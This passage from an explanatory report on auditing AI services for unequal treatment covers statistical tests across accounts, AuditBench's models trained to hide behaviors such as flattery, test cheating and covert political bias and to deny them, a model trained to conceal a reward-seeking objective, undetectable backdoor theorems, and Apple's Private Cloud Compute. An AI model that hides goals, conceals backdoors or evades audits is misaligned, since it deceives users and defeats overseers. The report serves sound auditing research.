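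In the one-word example, the normal account got "yes" 80% of the time and the altered answers were "yes" 60% of the time. If the provider alters only one answer in ten, the second account gets "yes" 78% of the time, so the gap between the accounts falls from 20 percentage points to two, and the MMD falls from 0.08 to 0.0008.

Chance variation in the estimated MMD shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of answers. To keep the signal equally clear of the noise, the tester has to increase n roughly in proportion to 1/e². *Boosting the Power of Kernel Two-Sample Tests* (2023) analyzes the same kind of mixture for a related test, and shows that power settles at a fixed level when the altered share shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. A share ten times smaller thus needs about 100 times as many answers. If 250 answers per account are enough when the provider alters everything, the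 requirements are roughly these:

| Share of answers altered | MMD relative to full value | Answers needed per account |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 250 |
| 20% | 0.04 | 6,250 |
| 10% | 0.01 | 25,000 |
| 1% | 0.0001 | 2,500,000 |

In a 2025 Berkeley study, Cai and colleagues mixed answers from 70-billion-parameter Llama models with answers from 8-bit versions of the same models. When 20% of the answers came from the 8-bit versions, the MMD test's power was about 5%, the same as its false-alarm rate. For smaller models, power stayed below 20% even when every answer came from the 8-bit version. Eight-bit weights change answers very little, so a hostile instruction that changed answers more would be easier to detect if it affected the same share of them.

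Larger samples help only up to a point, because they also make innocent differences detectable. The MMD between Perplexity's small Llama model and Meta's weights was about 0.03. If a provider made a change of that size to 1% of an account's answers, the MMD would be 0.000003. With millions of answers, a difference in the chips or software serving two accounts could easily produce a larger value.

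The 1/e² rule applies when the altered answers blend in with the normal ones. If an altered answer has a feature that normal answers never have, a single example is enough. By the 3/n bound, about 300 answers give a 95% chance of seeing one when the share is 1%. The results for *API-TAIL* include examples close to both patterns. For a Gemma model with long answers, power was almost unchanged, going from 0.98 to 0.95, when the substituted share was halved from 10% to 5% and the requests were doubled from 100 to 200. For a Qwen model replaced by its previous release, with short answers, halving the share required about four times as many requests to compensate.

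The number of answers needed also depends on how the altered answers are spread across prompts. Suppose a provider alters 4% of answers and the tester uses 25 prompts. If the changes are spread evenly, the tester needs about 625 times as many answers as if the provider altered every answer. If they all fall on one prompt, the tester needs only about 25 times as many, because squaring the differences gives one large difference more weight than many small ones. This is another reason to concentrate the prompts on a suspected topic.

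### What a pass means

A pass means that the test detected no difference on these prompts, between these accounts, at this time.

The result can depend on which prompts the tester uses. In the 2024 audit, the versions of Llama 3.1 8B served by the companies Fireworks AI and Groq both passed on Wikipedia text but failed on programming tasks. Only Fireworks AI's version also failed on general instructions.

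Results can also go out of date. Fang and colleagues found that all 16 models they tested were stable after seven weeks. When they retested 11 of the models after about six months, one, GLM-5, contradicted its original answers 16.5% of the time, up from 4.2%.

A pass is stronger evidence of equal treatment when the test has more power, meaning a higher chance of detecting a real difference. A tester can measure power even on a closed service by creating a difference. For some requests from one account, the tester adds an instruction, such as "leave out important warnings", or selects a cheaper model. The tester then mixes these answers into that account's sample at shares of 5%, 10% and 20%, and reruns the analysis many times to see how often the test detects each change. The report can then state, for example, that the test found no difference between the accounts and had an 80% chance of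 detecting the added instruction if it affected 20% of answers.

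## AuditBench and the search for behavior hidden in the weights

If a model treats users differently based only on the text they send, comparing two accounts that send identical prompts can't reveal it. Suppose training has made a model tend to give worse advice to anyone who writes like a particular journalist. Two testers who send the same prompt will get the same kind of answer, even if their payment cards and IP addresses differ, and the journalist will still get worse advice. Hiding the journalist's account from the provider wouldn't prevent this, because the weights respond to the writing.

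### How much a text reveals about its writer

In April 2026 the journalist Kelsey Piper gave Claude Opus 4.7 a 125-word passage from an unpublished draft and asked who wrote it. Claude named Piper, according to The Argument's *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*. It gave the same answer on a friend's computer and through the API, so Piper's account details can't explain the result. Claude failed to identify friends of Piper's who publish little under their own names, but it sometimes named other people in their circle. Semafor's *AI tools are making online anonymity increasingly difficult* (2026) reports that the writer Tom Chivers got the same result with a passage from a book he published in 2019. That is weaker evidence because the book may have been in Claude's training data.

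Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*. They gave models one text at a time, without web access or a list of candidates. The texts included 15,136 anonymous reviews, never made public, of papers submitted to a machine-learning conference in 2020. Claude Fable 5.2 named the right reviewer for 55% of them. Adding the conference's published list of reviewers to the prompt raised the figure to 76% on a sample of 2,000.

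For new Reddit comments, Fable's success rate was 31% overall. It ranged from 2% for people with no posts or comments in the same forum over the previous year to 69% for people with more than 500. When another model rewrote the comments to disguise their style, Claude Opus 5.5's success rate fell from 16.8% to 10.4%.

These tests show that a condition aimed at one person is technically plausible, at least if that person has published a lot. But in every test someone asked the model to name the author, so the results don't show that a model works out who is writing when nobody asks, or that its answers change as a result.

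A condition could also depend on a user's group, such as women or Nigerians. Zaman and Garimella (2026) collected the ChatGPT histories of 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan for *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*. The researchers removed messages in which users stated facts such as their age or gender, then had an open model, Llama 3.3 70B, guess each user's traits from the rest. Llama scored 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age bracket on F1, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1. The paper is inconsistent about whether the researchers also removed place names, so part of the country score may come from people mentioning their cities.

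Llama's errors followed stereotypes. It misidentified half of the women as men and about half of the Pakistanis as being from other countries, often the United States or Britain. If a model gave Pakistanis worse answers based on such guesses, about half of them would be unaffected, so a panel of Pakistani volunteers would show a weaker effect.

### The models in AuditBench

To measure how well an audit finds hidden conditions, researchers need models whose hidden conditions they already know. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Anthropic and its fellows program, contains 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviors. Some behaviors, such as flattering the user, appear in almost every conversation, while others, such as slightly favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions, appear only on certain topics.

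One of the 14, Contextual Optimism, clearly depends on who the user claims to be. The model gives only positive feedback to users who present themselves as Anthropic researchers and behaves normally with everyone else.

Each behavior comes in four versions. In two, the model learned the behavior from example conversations, and in the other two, from documents that describe it. The researchers then trained every model not to disclose its behavior. The milder form of this training showed the model answers to imitate that did not disclose the behavior, while the stronger form also penalized answers that did. Sheshadri and colleagues report in their summary of the project that, before this training, the models trained on documents disclosed their behavior in response to about half of a set of probing prompts, and those trained on conversations in response to about 9%.

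### The automated investigator

Another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, acted as the investigator. It questioned a model until it had written 25,000 tokens, then submitted ten guesses. A run counted as a success if a separate language model judged that any of the guesses matched the hidden behavior. The researchers ran this test 16 times for each of the 56 models with each of 13 sets of tools, or 11,648 runs in total.

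In the basic setup, the investigator could only chat, which included writing its own system prompts. The other 12 setups each added one tool:

- **Black-box tools.** Prefilling forces the model's answer to begin with words the investigator chooses. Text completion has the model continue a piece of raw text outside the chat format. User persona sampling has it write the user's next message. A fourth tool supplies transcripts from Petri, Anthropic's program for provoking bad behavior in models.
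- **Aided black-box tools.** These are versions of prefilling, text completion and user persona sampling in which a helper model writes 20 or 100 varied inputs at once and returns all the results.
- **White-box tools.** Five tools read or alter the numbers that the model computes internally while it processes text.

Sheshadri and colleagues report these success rates across all 56 models:

| Investigator's tools | Successful runs |
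|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat and one unaided sampling tool (prefilling, text completion or user persona sampling) | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Chat and Petri transcripts | 30.9% |
| Chat and aided prefilling | 51.6% |
| Chat and aided user persona sampling | 53.2% |
| Chat and aided text completion | 58.0% |
| Chat and a white-box tool that pushes the model toward honesty | 22.3% |

Allowing ten guesses makes success fairly easy. Every model also had a hidden behavior to find, so the benchmark measures something like statistical power but does not measure false alarms. An investigator that must always submit ten guesses would also submit ten about an ordinary model.

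The investigator's success depended as much on how the model had learned its behavior as on the tools. Averaged across tools, it succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models that had learned from documents and received the milder training against confession, but in only 22.2% on models that had learned from conversations and received the stronger training. With aided text completion, it succeeded in 86.6% of runs on the first group. On the second, no tool improved on plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

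An auditor of a real model doesn't know which group the model resembles, and so doesn't know how much a clean result should lower suspicion. If the auditor initially thinks there is a 10% chance of hidden behavior, and the audit never flags a model without it, then an audit that succeeds 86.6% of the time lowers that chance to about 1.5% when it finds nothing. With a 22.2% success rate, the chance falls only to about 8%.

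### Why the aided tools did best

The unaided and aided tools give the same kind of access to the model, so the difference comes from how the investigator used them. The investigator never tried unaided text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it. When it had prefilling, it often chose opening words that the model would probably have written anyway. The helper model made up for this by trying dozens of different situations each time, which matters when a behavior appears in only a few of them.

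Some tools misled the investigator. Pushing a model toward honesty often made it claim faults it didn't have, and the investigator then spent its time on those. When given Petri's transcripts, the investigator tended to pursue whatever Petri had found. This helped it find a habit of deferring to mistaken users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17 with chat alone, but it found a hidden concern for animal welfare in only 37 runs, down from 60.

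White-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, but made results slightly worse on models with the stronger training against confession. Even good evidence from inside a model didn't always lead to the right guess. One tool showed that a model's internal activity was related to competitive programming, but the investigator still failed to discover that the model cheats on programming tests.

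These comparisons depend partly on the investigator, Haiku 4.5. It is far from the strongest model now available, and a stronger one might need less help and use the white-box tools better. The researchers also tuned their tools on 12 of the 56 models, which may have raised the scores a little. They caution that a behavior planted by brief, narrow training may be easier to find than one that develops gradually.

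### User persona sampling

A chat model receives a conversation as one text, with markers that show where each speaker's turn begins. Normally the text ends with the marker that opens the assistant's turn, and the model writes an answer. In user persona sampling, the auditor ends the text with the marker that opens the user's turn, so the model writes what a user might say. Training a model not to confess a hidden behavior covers only what it writes as the assistant, so the users it invents can still resemble those in its training data, including users who trigger the behavior.

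With Contextual Optimism, the invented users often said they worked at Anthropic, so the investigator compared the feedback the model gave people from different AI companies, much as CrowdStrike had compared DeepSeek's responses across stated identities. On the two models with the milder training against confession, aided user persona sampling led to the right conclusion in 15 of 16 runs on one and 14 of 16 on the other. Chat alone rarely did, and none of the white-box tools helped.

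This addresses a weakness of paired prompts, which can only test identities that someone has thought of. CrowdStrike knew enough about Chinese politics to try Tibet and Falun Gong. An auditor who doesn't suspect any particular identity could have the model generate users, then run paired tests on the ones that keep appearing.

But the evidence for this use comes from a single behavior, triggered by an affiliation that users state openly. If a model responded to one journalist's prose style, its invented users might write in that style without the auditor noticing. A fault in the training data also made many of the models add invented user messages to their answers at first, which could have distorted tests of this tool. The researchers corrected the data, retrained the affected models and repeated the experiments.

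A more basic obstacle for outsiders is that user persona sampling requires control over the markers, and text completion requires leaving them out. Sheshadri and colleagues count both as black-box tools because neither uses the model's internals, but they compare only the chat tools to what most APIs provide. The 35.5% result for chat alone is therefore the most relevant to a tester who can only send requests and read answers. Such a tester could still have a helper model write 100 varied chat prompts, but that setup was not among the 13.

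### The auditing game of 2025

An earlier experiment compared ordinary API access with much fuller access. VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive* (2025) describes how Anthropic trained a version of Claude to pursue whatever a reward model would score highly, even when users would not want it. The model learned of 52 invented quirks of reward models, such as a liking for recipes with chocolate, and learned to keep its objective secret.

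Four teams of researchers then tried to discover the objective. Three teams had the weights and samples of the training data, and all three succeeded. The fourth had only API access and failed despite extensive efforts. This suggests that access matters, but the evidence is thin because only one team worked without the weights. If access made no difference and exactly one of the four teams failed, it would be the API team one time in four.

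Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) gave the same task to an automated investigator, which succeeded in 13% of attempts. When Anthropic ran many investigators in parallel and pooled their findings, the rate rose to 42%. Success depended on interpretability tools and a search engine for the training data.

Black-box tools did best in AuditBench, but none of its 13 setups included the training data, so its ranking can't show how a search of that data would compare. Its white-box tools also helped most on models trained on documents, a training method that the earlier game had inspired.

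Both experiments asked for a general description of a hidden behavior. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a 2026 position paper, describes a related worry, which it calls a secret loyalty, where a model's outputs advance one actor's interests without disclosure to users or auditors. In May 2026, researchers reported that black-box audits rarely detected a hidden loyalty that appeared only under narrow conditions, although the audits did better when the auditors knew whom the loyalty served.

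### The theorem on undetectable backdoors

Black-box testing will fail to find some hidden conditions, however skilled the auditor is. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved this for classifiers in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022). A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into categories. For example, it might sort loan applications into those to approve and those to reject. A backdoor is a hidden mechanism that lets anyone with a secret key change the classifier's decision by slightly altering the input.

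The proof assumes that secure digital signatures exist, meaning signatures that nobody can forge in a practical amount of time without the key. Let h be any classifier and h′ a version with the backdoor. Then for every tester A who lacks the key, works within a practical (polynomial) amount of time and can query both versions,

Pr[A finds an input x with h(x) ≠ h′(x)] ≤ negl(λ)

Here λ is a security setting that determines the length of the key, and negl(λ) shrinks faster than 1/λᶜ for every constant c. With a reasonably long key, the probability is effectively zero.

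The theorem shows that no general procedure can certify an arbitrary classifier free of backdoors by querying it. This holds even if the tester has an honest copy for comparison, which no outside tester of ChatGPT has. More queries don't help in practice, because extra clean trials only lower the 3/n ceiling on how often something happens in ordinary use, and the theorem concerns inputs that ordinary use will essentially never produce.

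This also limits what the theorem implies about unequal treatment. Only someone with the key can produce an input that triggers the backdoor, so a journalist's everyday messages won't trigger it. If a model responds to the journalist's style or opinions instead, a tester with samples of the journalist's writing can trigger the same response, and the theorem does not protect the provider from detection. The theorem is more relevant when people who hold a key get secret privileges, or when a provider adds the key to chosen users' requests before they reach the model. To add the key this way, the provider must know whose requests they are.

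Goldwasser and colleagues proved a stronger result for two training methods, random Fourier features and one for networks with a single hidden layer. With either method, even an inspector who has the full weights and training data can't efficiently tell a backdoored model from one without a backdoor, provided that certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. Large language models use neither method. The paper left open whether a backdoor could be hidden equally well in models trained in other ways, and it doesn't suggest that any commercial model contains one.

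### What weights and training data add

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) gives a partial answer for ordinary language models. Suppose someone plants a condition only by adding training examples, with the bad response for those that meet the condition and a normal response for the rest. If the training works, the model has learned the condition from those examples, so a defender with as many labeled examples can run the same training and learn it too. A condition that is too hard to learn from examples can't be planted this way. In experiments on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, no backdoor both worked for the attacker and resisted reconstruction.

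The defender in this argument already has examples of inputs that trigger the behavior, and Kaneko points out that the weights alone don't supply them. For unequal treatment, these would be requests from people who received worse answers, and an auditor who had them would already have found the problem. The result is more useful after a complaint, when an inspector wants to know who else is affected. It doesn't apply if someone altered the weights directly or tampered with the randomness used in training.

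Even so, an auditor with the weights can do much that an API customer can't. Like CrowdStrike with DeepSeek-R1, the auditor can run the model in private and send as many prompts as the budget allows. The auditor can also use the aided tools that did best in AuditBench. But those tools helped little on its hardest models, for which the auditor would need another source of ideas.

Training data can be such a source. If the provider used examples to plant a condition, searching the data for a suspected person, company or country might find them, even if the model was later trained not to confess. The search works only if the provider hands over the files that contain those examples. It would also miss the stronger kind of backdoor that Goldwasser and colleagues describe, which leaves the data untouched and relies on tampering with the random numbers used in training. They suggest requiring proof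 that the developer followed the declared training procedure with honestly chosen random numbers, but they expect such proofs to take considerably more work than the training itself.

Few outsiders can demand a model's weights or training data, although a regulator such as the European Commission may be able to. Anyone who inspected the weights would then have to confirm that the company uses the same ones to serve the public.

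## Apple's Private Cloud Compute, a service that hides who is asking

Paired prompts, test accounts and audits of the weights all look for unequal treatment. A provider can also give up much of its ability to treat users differently by building a service whose servers never learn who sent a request. Apple introduced such a service, Private Cloud Compute (PCC), in 2024. It handles Apple Intelligence requests that are too demanding for an iPhone, iPad or Mac to process itself, such as summarizing an email.

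If the servers receive nothing that tells users apart, they must draw answers to a request x from the same distribution for any two users u and v, so P(· | x, u) = P(· | x, v). This would protect even a rare target whom a sample of accounts would almost certainly miss. But this protection depends on how the service works inside, so outsiders have to examine the software and hardware as well as the answers.

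### Non-targetability

Apple designed PCC for privacy, and equal treatment is a side effect. One of the five requirements in Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* is non-targetability, which means an attacker can't target particular users' data without trying to compromise the whole system, and an attack that wide is more likely to be noticed. The requirement applies even to attackers who tamper with servers on their way to a data center.

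The definition concerns only stolen data, but the same measures would also hinder a company that wanted to give one journalist bad advice, because it would have to pick out that journalist's requests. Another requirement, stateless computation, means that PCC may use a request only to answer it and must then delete it. A service that meets this requirement can't keep a running tally like the one OpenAI used to reroute flagged accounts.

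### From the phone to the server

Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, trace a request through the system. Combined with Apple's own description, the steps are:

1. The device identifies itself to an Apple service, which checks whether it may use PCC. If so, the service issues a long-lived pass called a token granting token. It does this with a blind signature, so it never learns what the finished token looks like.
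2. The device sends this token to another Apple service and gets back a batch of one-time tokens, also blind-signed. The exchange goes through a relay that a different company runs, which hides the device's IP address from Apple.
3. When the user makes a request, the device asks for servers. A load balancer, which spreads work across machines, offers a small set of them without knowing who is asking.
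4. The device checks each server's attestation against a public log of software versions.
5. The device encrypts the request, along with the token granting token, so that only the servers that passed can read it. It then attaches a one-time token and sends everything through the relay.
6. An Apple gateway checks the one-time token. A server then decrypts the request, checks the token granting token, answers, and deletes the data.

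The relay company learns the IP address but can't read the request, while Apple's server can read the request but doesn't receive the IP address. The two companies could match requests to IP addresses by pooling their records, so the protection depends on them not doing so.

According to Apple, the load balancer offers the servers most likely to be ready, so the choice of servers isn't purely random, although Dittmar and colleagues describe it that way. Equal treatment depends on the load balancer being unable to base its choice on the user. Apple also says the choices are open to statistical audit, which should expose a load balancer that steers requests toward a compromised server. Trail of Bits, a security company, objected in *PCC*, its review of the 2024 announcement, that an attacker who controlled both the load balancer and the server could probably fake the statistics unless the audit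 took place at the network level.

### Blind signatures

Hiding a device's IP address would do little to conceal the user's identity if the device then logged in with an account name. But PCC is free to users and expensive to run, so Apple needs to block unauthorized users. It can do this with a blind signature, which lets Apple approve a token without seeing it.

PCC uses a version based on RSA, a common encryption and signature method. Apple publishes two numbers, N and e, and keeps a third, d, secret. They are related so that raising a number to the power e and then to the power d gives back the original number, if one keeps only the remainder after dividing by N. The device picks a random token m and a random blinding number r, and the exchange goes as follows:

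- The device sends Apple m × rᵉ.
- Apple raises this to the power d, which gives mᵈ × r, and sends it back.
- The device divides by r. The result, mᵈ, is Apple's signature on m.

Anyone can check the signature by raising it to the power e, which gives m.

In a small example, N = 33, e = 3 and d = 7, the token is 5, and the blinding number is 2. The device computes 5 × 2³ = 40 and sends Apple the remainder after dividing by 33, which is 7. Apple computes 7⁷ and returns its remainder, 28, which the device divides by 2 to get 14. When the device later presents the token 5 with the signature 14, the gateway confirms that 14³ leaves a remainder of 5.

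Apple has a record that this device asked for a signature on 7. But 7 could also have come from other tokens with other blinding numbers, such as a token of 7 with a blinding number of 1, so Apple can't use the record to recognize the 5, even with more computing power. Real systems use numbers with hundreds of digits and add steps to prevent forgery.

A dishonest signer could still make a user's tokens recognizable by signing them with a key it uses for nobody else, so the method also requires every device to receive the same public key.

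### Attestation and the transparency log

A PCC server computes a short fingerprint of the software it is running, which would change if anyone altered the code. It signs the fingerprint with a key that its security chip protects, producing a signed statement called an attestation. The user's device encrypts a request only to servers whose fingerprints appear in Apple's transparency log.

The log is a public, append-only list of the software that PCC servers may run. Apple promises to publish each version's software within 90 days of its entry in the log, or sooner if the relevant update comes out first. Nobody can remove an entry without detection, because each state of the log has its own fingerprint, and anyone who kept an old fingerprint can check that the new log still contains the old entries.

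Suppose Apple wanted to run a hostile version of the software for 50 journalists. If it left that version out of the log, the journalists' phones would not send anything to the servers running it. If it added the version to the log, anyone could notice the extra entry and later inspect the software. Apple would also have no way to direct the journalists' requests to those servers. If the hostile version ran on 1% of the servers, it would receive about 1% of everyone's requests, including the journalists'. To reach the journalists reliably, Apple would have to put the hostile behavior into the software that serves everybody, and that software would have to recognize the journalists from what they send.

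The log has weak points. A malicious version of the server software could run for up to 90 days before outsiders could examine it. Apple could also show one phone a different log from everyone else's, and people would notice only if they compared copies. As Trail of Bits pointed out, Apple effectively owns the keys behind the attestations, so users still have to trust Apple not to certify a server that misreports the software it runs.

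An attestation also doesn't show that the software is secure. Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) describes a flaw in PCC's server software for which Apple paid a researcher $150,000 in 2026.

### The WiSec study

Dittmar and colleagues presented the first independent analysis of PCC's on-device software at WiSec, a wireless and mobile security conference, on June 30, 2026. The researchers are mainly from the Hasso Plattner Institute and TU Darmstadt in Germany.

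PCC has no public API, and Apple's devices let only approved Apple programs use it. Dittmar and colleagues got around this by switching off two of macOS's security protections on a Mac mini, which let their own program send any text to the background process that handles PCC requests. They used this access to build a chatbot and run two standard multiple-choice benchmarks. In their talk, they said they had sent more than 40,000 requests in total.

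The paper concludes that PCC's answers do not depend on earlier requests, but the evidence for this is thin. The chatbot used in the study sent each question without the earlier conversation, so an answer that referred to a previous question would have suggested that PCC had stored it. The paper reports no such answer, but it describes no experiment designed to produce one. A model that had stored the previous question would usually still answer the next one with a single letter, which would not refer to the previous question.

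A tester could check directly for memory between requests by telling the model an invented fact in one request and asking about it in the next. If the model failed to recall the fact in all of 300 attempts, the 3/n bound would put the rate of open recall at no more than about 1%. To look for subtler effects, the tester could give some tokens a long history of medical questions and others a history of programming questions, then send all of them the same prompts and compare the answers. Even if neither test found an effect, that wouldn't show that Apple deletes requests, because it could store them without using them in its answers.

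PCC has also changed since these tests. According to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' published documents, an updated version of Apple's security guide covers an agent that holds conversations over a persistent connection "with bounded cross-request state." The agent's answers presumably depend on earlier requests in the same conversation.

The researchers also reported that the model stayed the same from December 2025 to early March 2026, although Apple and Google had announced a new one in January. They repeated selected requests and got the same results, but they don't say how many. This check would probably expose a switch to a very different model but could miss a small update. If an update changed 5% of answers, 20 repeated requests would all match the originals 36% of the time.

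The study did not test whether PCC treats users alike. All the tokens came from a limited number of devices in the researchers' laboratory, and the paper does not compare the answers that different devices received.

### Documented and actual token checks

The researchers had more direct evidence about the tokens, because they could alter them and see whether PCC still answered. They found three differences from Apple's design:

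| Expected check | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Each one-time token must derive from the token granting token sent with it | Swap in tokens from another Mac | PCC answered, even when only one kind of token came from the other Mac |
| A one-time token works once | Restore and reuse a spent token | The same token worked two to five times |
| The token granting token must have a valid signature | Overwrite the signature with zeros | PCC answered |

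These lapses make PCC easier to misuse, but none of them reveals to Apple who sent a request. They matter here mainly because outsiders use Apple's documents to judge the parts they can't test. Apple's documentation describes the first check, and its published source code contains the signature check, which seems to be switched off in the live service. Someone relying on the code would therefore have wrongly concluded that the service performs the signature check. The updated guide also describes settings that control a server's behavior while it is running, so the same software can behave differently at different times.

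Every encrypted request contains a token granting token. The token doesn't name anyone, but a device keeps using the same one, so a server could in principle recognize a returning device and answer it differently without knowing whose it was. Cryptography doesn't prevent this, so users depend on the server software to ignore and delete the token. This is why it matters whether outsiders can inspect that software.

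Dittmar and colleagues reported all their findings to Apple before publication. Apple thanked them and clarified its documentation but did not change the protocol or the checks.

### Inspecting software that outsiders can't rebuild

Apple gives researchers an unusual amount to inspect. Its *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes tools for checking the log's consistency, downloading each release and running the server software on a Mac. Apple has also published the source code of some important components. It offers up to $1 million for a remote attack that lets someone run their own code on PCC, and up to $250,000 for access to a user's request data outside the protected servers. The listed rewards are all for security and privacy failures, not for showing that some users get worse answers.

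A reproducible build lets anyone compile the published source code and get an identical copy of the program that the company runs, so a researcher can read the source and know that it describes the real program. PCC's builds aren't reproducible, and much of its source is missing. Outsiders have to work backward from the finished programs, which lack the function names that would help explain them. A hidden condition would be in the published files, but finding it could take months of skilled work.

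The model is even less open. Researchers who run the server software on a Mac get demonstration models, so they can't use this setup to study the weights used to answer the public. Apple also commissioned an outside audit, but says it covered the controls over provisioning, the process of preparing servers for use. Such an audit can support trust in the hardware without showing anything about the model's answers.

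### The extension to Google Cloud

PCC originally ran only on Apple's own chips. In June 2026 Apple announced that the most demanding requests, such as those that need complex reasoning or other software tools, would run in Google's data centers. The models for the new generation of Apple Intelligence build on the technology behind Google's Gemini. Apple's older PCC servers still run alongside the new ones.

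In *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, Apple promises to meet the same five requirements on different hardware: Nvidia graphics chips, Intel processors and Google's Titan security chip. Apple still decides which software runs, and its devices reject any it hasn't approved. It keeps an append-only ledger of all the Google hardware in the system. For components that an attacker could use to extract user data, the attestation must rely on security hardware from at least two independent vendors, so a single compromised or broken chip should not be enough to fake it.

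Apple and Google built an open-source version of the software that runs underneath PCC on Google's machines, according to *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026). Its open code would make this layer easier to inspect than Apple's closed programs.

Apple had not yet delivered much of this at launch. It said it would be "gradually ramping towards the complete set of protections" during a summer preview. It also promised to publish all the software, provide research tools, give researchers access to live servers and update its security guide later in the year. In July, InfoQ (2026) still described the service as a preview and the updated guide as planned. ConductAtlas's list of the updated guide's contents has no chapter on Google Cloud, and ConductAtlas had recorded no further change when it last captured the guide on October 21.

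Apple could have finished the protections before documenting them, so the missing chapter doesn't prove that they are absent. But until Apple confirms that the ramp is over and outsiders have examined the result, the evidence about PCC on Apple's own chips doesn't apply to PCC on Google Cloud. The WiSec tests ended before Apple announced the extension to Google Cloud.

### Google's Private AI Compute

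Google runs a similar service for its own products, called Private AI Compute, which also uses a relay to hide IP addresses. The security company NCC Group (2025) audited the service and found that the timing of traffic through the relay might reveal a targeted user under particular conditions, though it rated the chance of exploitation as low. Meta says its Private Processing also combines anonymous credentials with a relay.

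Outsiders can check less at Google than at Apple. *OpenPcc* (2026), a paper that proposes an open alternative, notes that Google's software is closed and that no finished program is available to inspect. Google's relay may hide users' identities well, but the public has to rely largely on Google and its auditors to know whether it does.

In September 2026 Google also added memory that persists across a user's devices (Google DeepMind, *Advancing Private AI Compute with secure, server-side memory*, 2026). Stored memory can make answers differ between users even if nobody at Google can read it or knows whose it is.

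Secure hardware alone doesn't hide identity either. At a conference in June, Apple's security chief, Ivan Krstić, presented a four-level ranking of cloud AI services, which Converge Digest's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute Beyond Apple Data Centers* (2026) summarizes. A level 1 service runs in a sealed environment that outsiders can audit, but anonymous login and non-targetability start only at level 2. Apple's ranking suits its own product, but the distinction is useful because a level 1 service could prove which program it runs while that program receives every customer's name.

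### Identity signals that remain

PCC removes the account name and IP address, but the server still has to read the text of the request. Trail of Bits noted that Apple can strip personal details from the data around a request but has virtually no way to strip them all from the request itself. Many requests contain a lot of these details. For example, when someone asks the Mail app to summarize a message, the message often contains the recipient's name, and a longer text may identify its writer by style alone. A model whose weights respond to such clues could still treat users differently, despite PCC's anonymity.

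In one test in the WiSec study, researchers gave the model identical résumés under names that suggested different demographic groups, and it declined to choose between them. When they forced a choice, it always picked the first résumé. This is mildly reassuring about names in the text, but the test concerns job applicants a user describes, not the user.

The researchers found that an app's request to the PCC process on the device specifies a language, the feature in use and the model, along with the text. Together these fields can describe a very small group of users, even though each one alone describes a large group. Suppose PCC receives a million requests an hour, one in 10,000 is in a certain language, and one in 100 uses a certain feature. If the two are unrelated, only about one request an hour will have both. A provider whose server received both fields could then guess that successive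 requests came from the same few people. It could also treat everyone who uses one language worse without identifying anyone.

The largest remaining gap is the software on the phone. An iPhone stores its owner's name, contacts and location. It also does much of the work that OpenAI's servers do for ChatGPT, such as assembling the prompt and selecting the model, and it determines whether to use PCC at all. The user can't see whether a request goes to PCC, and Dittmar and colleagues found no setting to keep all requests on the device. If Apple sent certain people a version of iOS that added a hostile sentence to their prompts, PCC's servers would answer the altered prompts. The transparency log wouldn't reveal the change, because it covers only the servers' software.

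But a phone is much easier for outsiders to examine than a data center. With methods like those in the WiSec study, a tester could capture the request on two devices before encryption and compare them line by line. The tester could see an added sentence or a different model name without collecting thousands of samples. The method works only on devices the tester controls, so someone who feared being a target would have to hand over their own phone. It is also harder on iPhones than on Macs. The researchers used a special iPhone that Apple makes for security research, which an ordinary target wouldn't have.

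### The cost to account-based safeguards

A provider can't easily stop dangerous users if it has no way to tell its users apart. OpenAI's risk tallies and Anthropic's detection of linked accounts both depend on information about the customer, but PCC's servers don't have users' IP addresses, payment details or account histories.

They can still judge each request by its content, and Dittmar and colleagues say Apple filters requests much as other companies do. But checking each request separately can't reveal that someone has split a dangerous task into 50 harmless-looking questions.

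Apple can also limit the use of each anonymous token. The researchers could make about 1,000 requests a day with one token-granting token. Another limit sometimes disabled a token for one or two months, in one case after 400 consecutive requests in a day. But the researchers could obtain six tokens from one device before Apple stopped issuing more, which loosens both limits.

Even so, requiring a physical Apple device makes large-scale abuse expensive. The researchers used more than 60 tokens for about 40,000 requests. At that rate, the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to three Chinese developers would take roughly 24,000 tokens, or 4,000 devices at six tokens each. A patient attacker could use fewer devices, since the limits expire.

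The token granting token could support stronger measures against abuse. Apple can already block one, which stops the device from using it to get new one-time tokens. Apple also includes the token in each request so that a server could act on abuse, but says it does not currently use the token this way. If it did, PCC could penalize a device for its earlier requests without learning who owned it. Answers would then depend on a user's history again, and a wrongly flagged user would have the same complaint as OpenAI's customers. Any safeguard based on past behavior must recognize returning users, even if only by a pseudonym.

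Anonymity can also hide faults from the provider. Trail of Bits warned that PCC's restricted logs might not give Apple's engineers enough information to notice a decline in the model's performance. Privacy rules caused a similar problem for Anthropic when it had routing faults in 2025. If PCC mistakenly gave worse answers to speakers of one language, Apple might be slow to find out.

Blind signatures could preserve some kinds of special access. A provider could verify that someone is a security professional, then blind-sign a token with a key reserved for that group. The token would show that the request came from an approved professional but not which one. If the provider announced the rule, outsiders could test the difference in treatment. The anonymity would depend on the size of the group, since a token that only 30 people hold narrows the sender down to those 30.

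## Attested hardware and cryptographic proofs of which model answered

Apple can hide its users' identities from its servers because it makes their phones and doesn't charge them for each request. The provider of an ordinary API has to bill someone, so it usually knows which customer sent a request. The provider could still try to prove to every customer that the same published configuration (code, weights and settings) produced their answer. The proof could come from a chip that attests to what it is running, or from cryptography that needs no trusted chip.

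### Inference in a trusted execution environment

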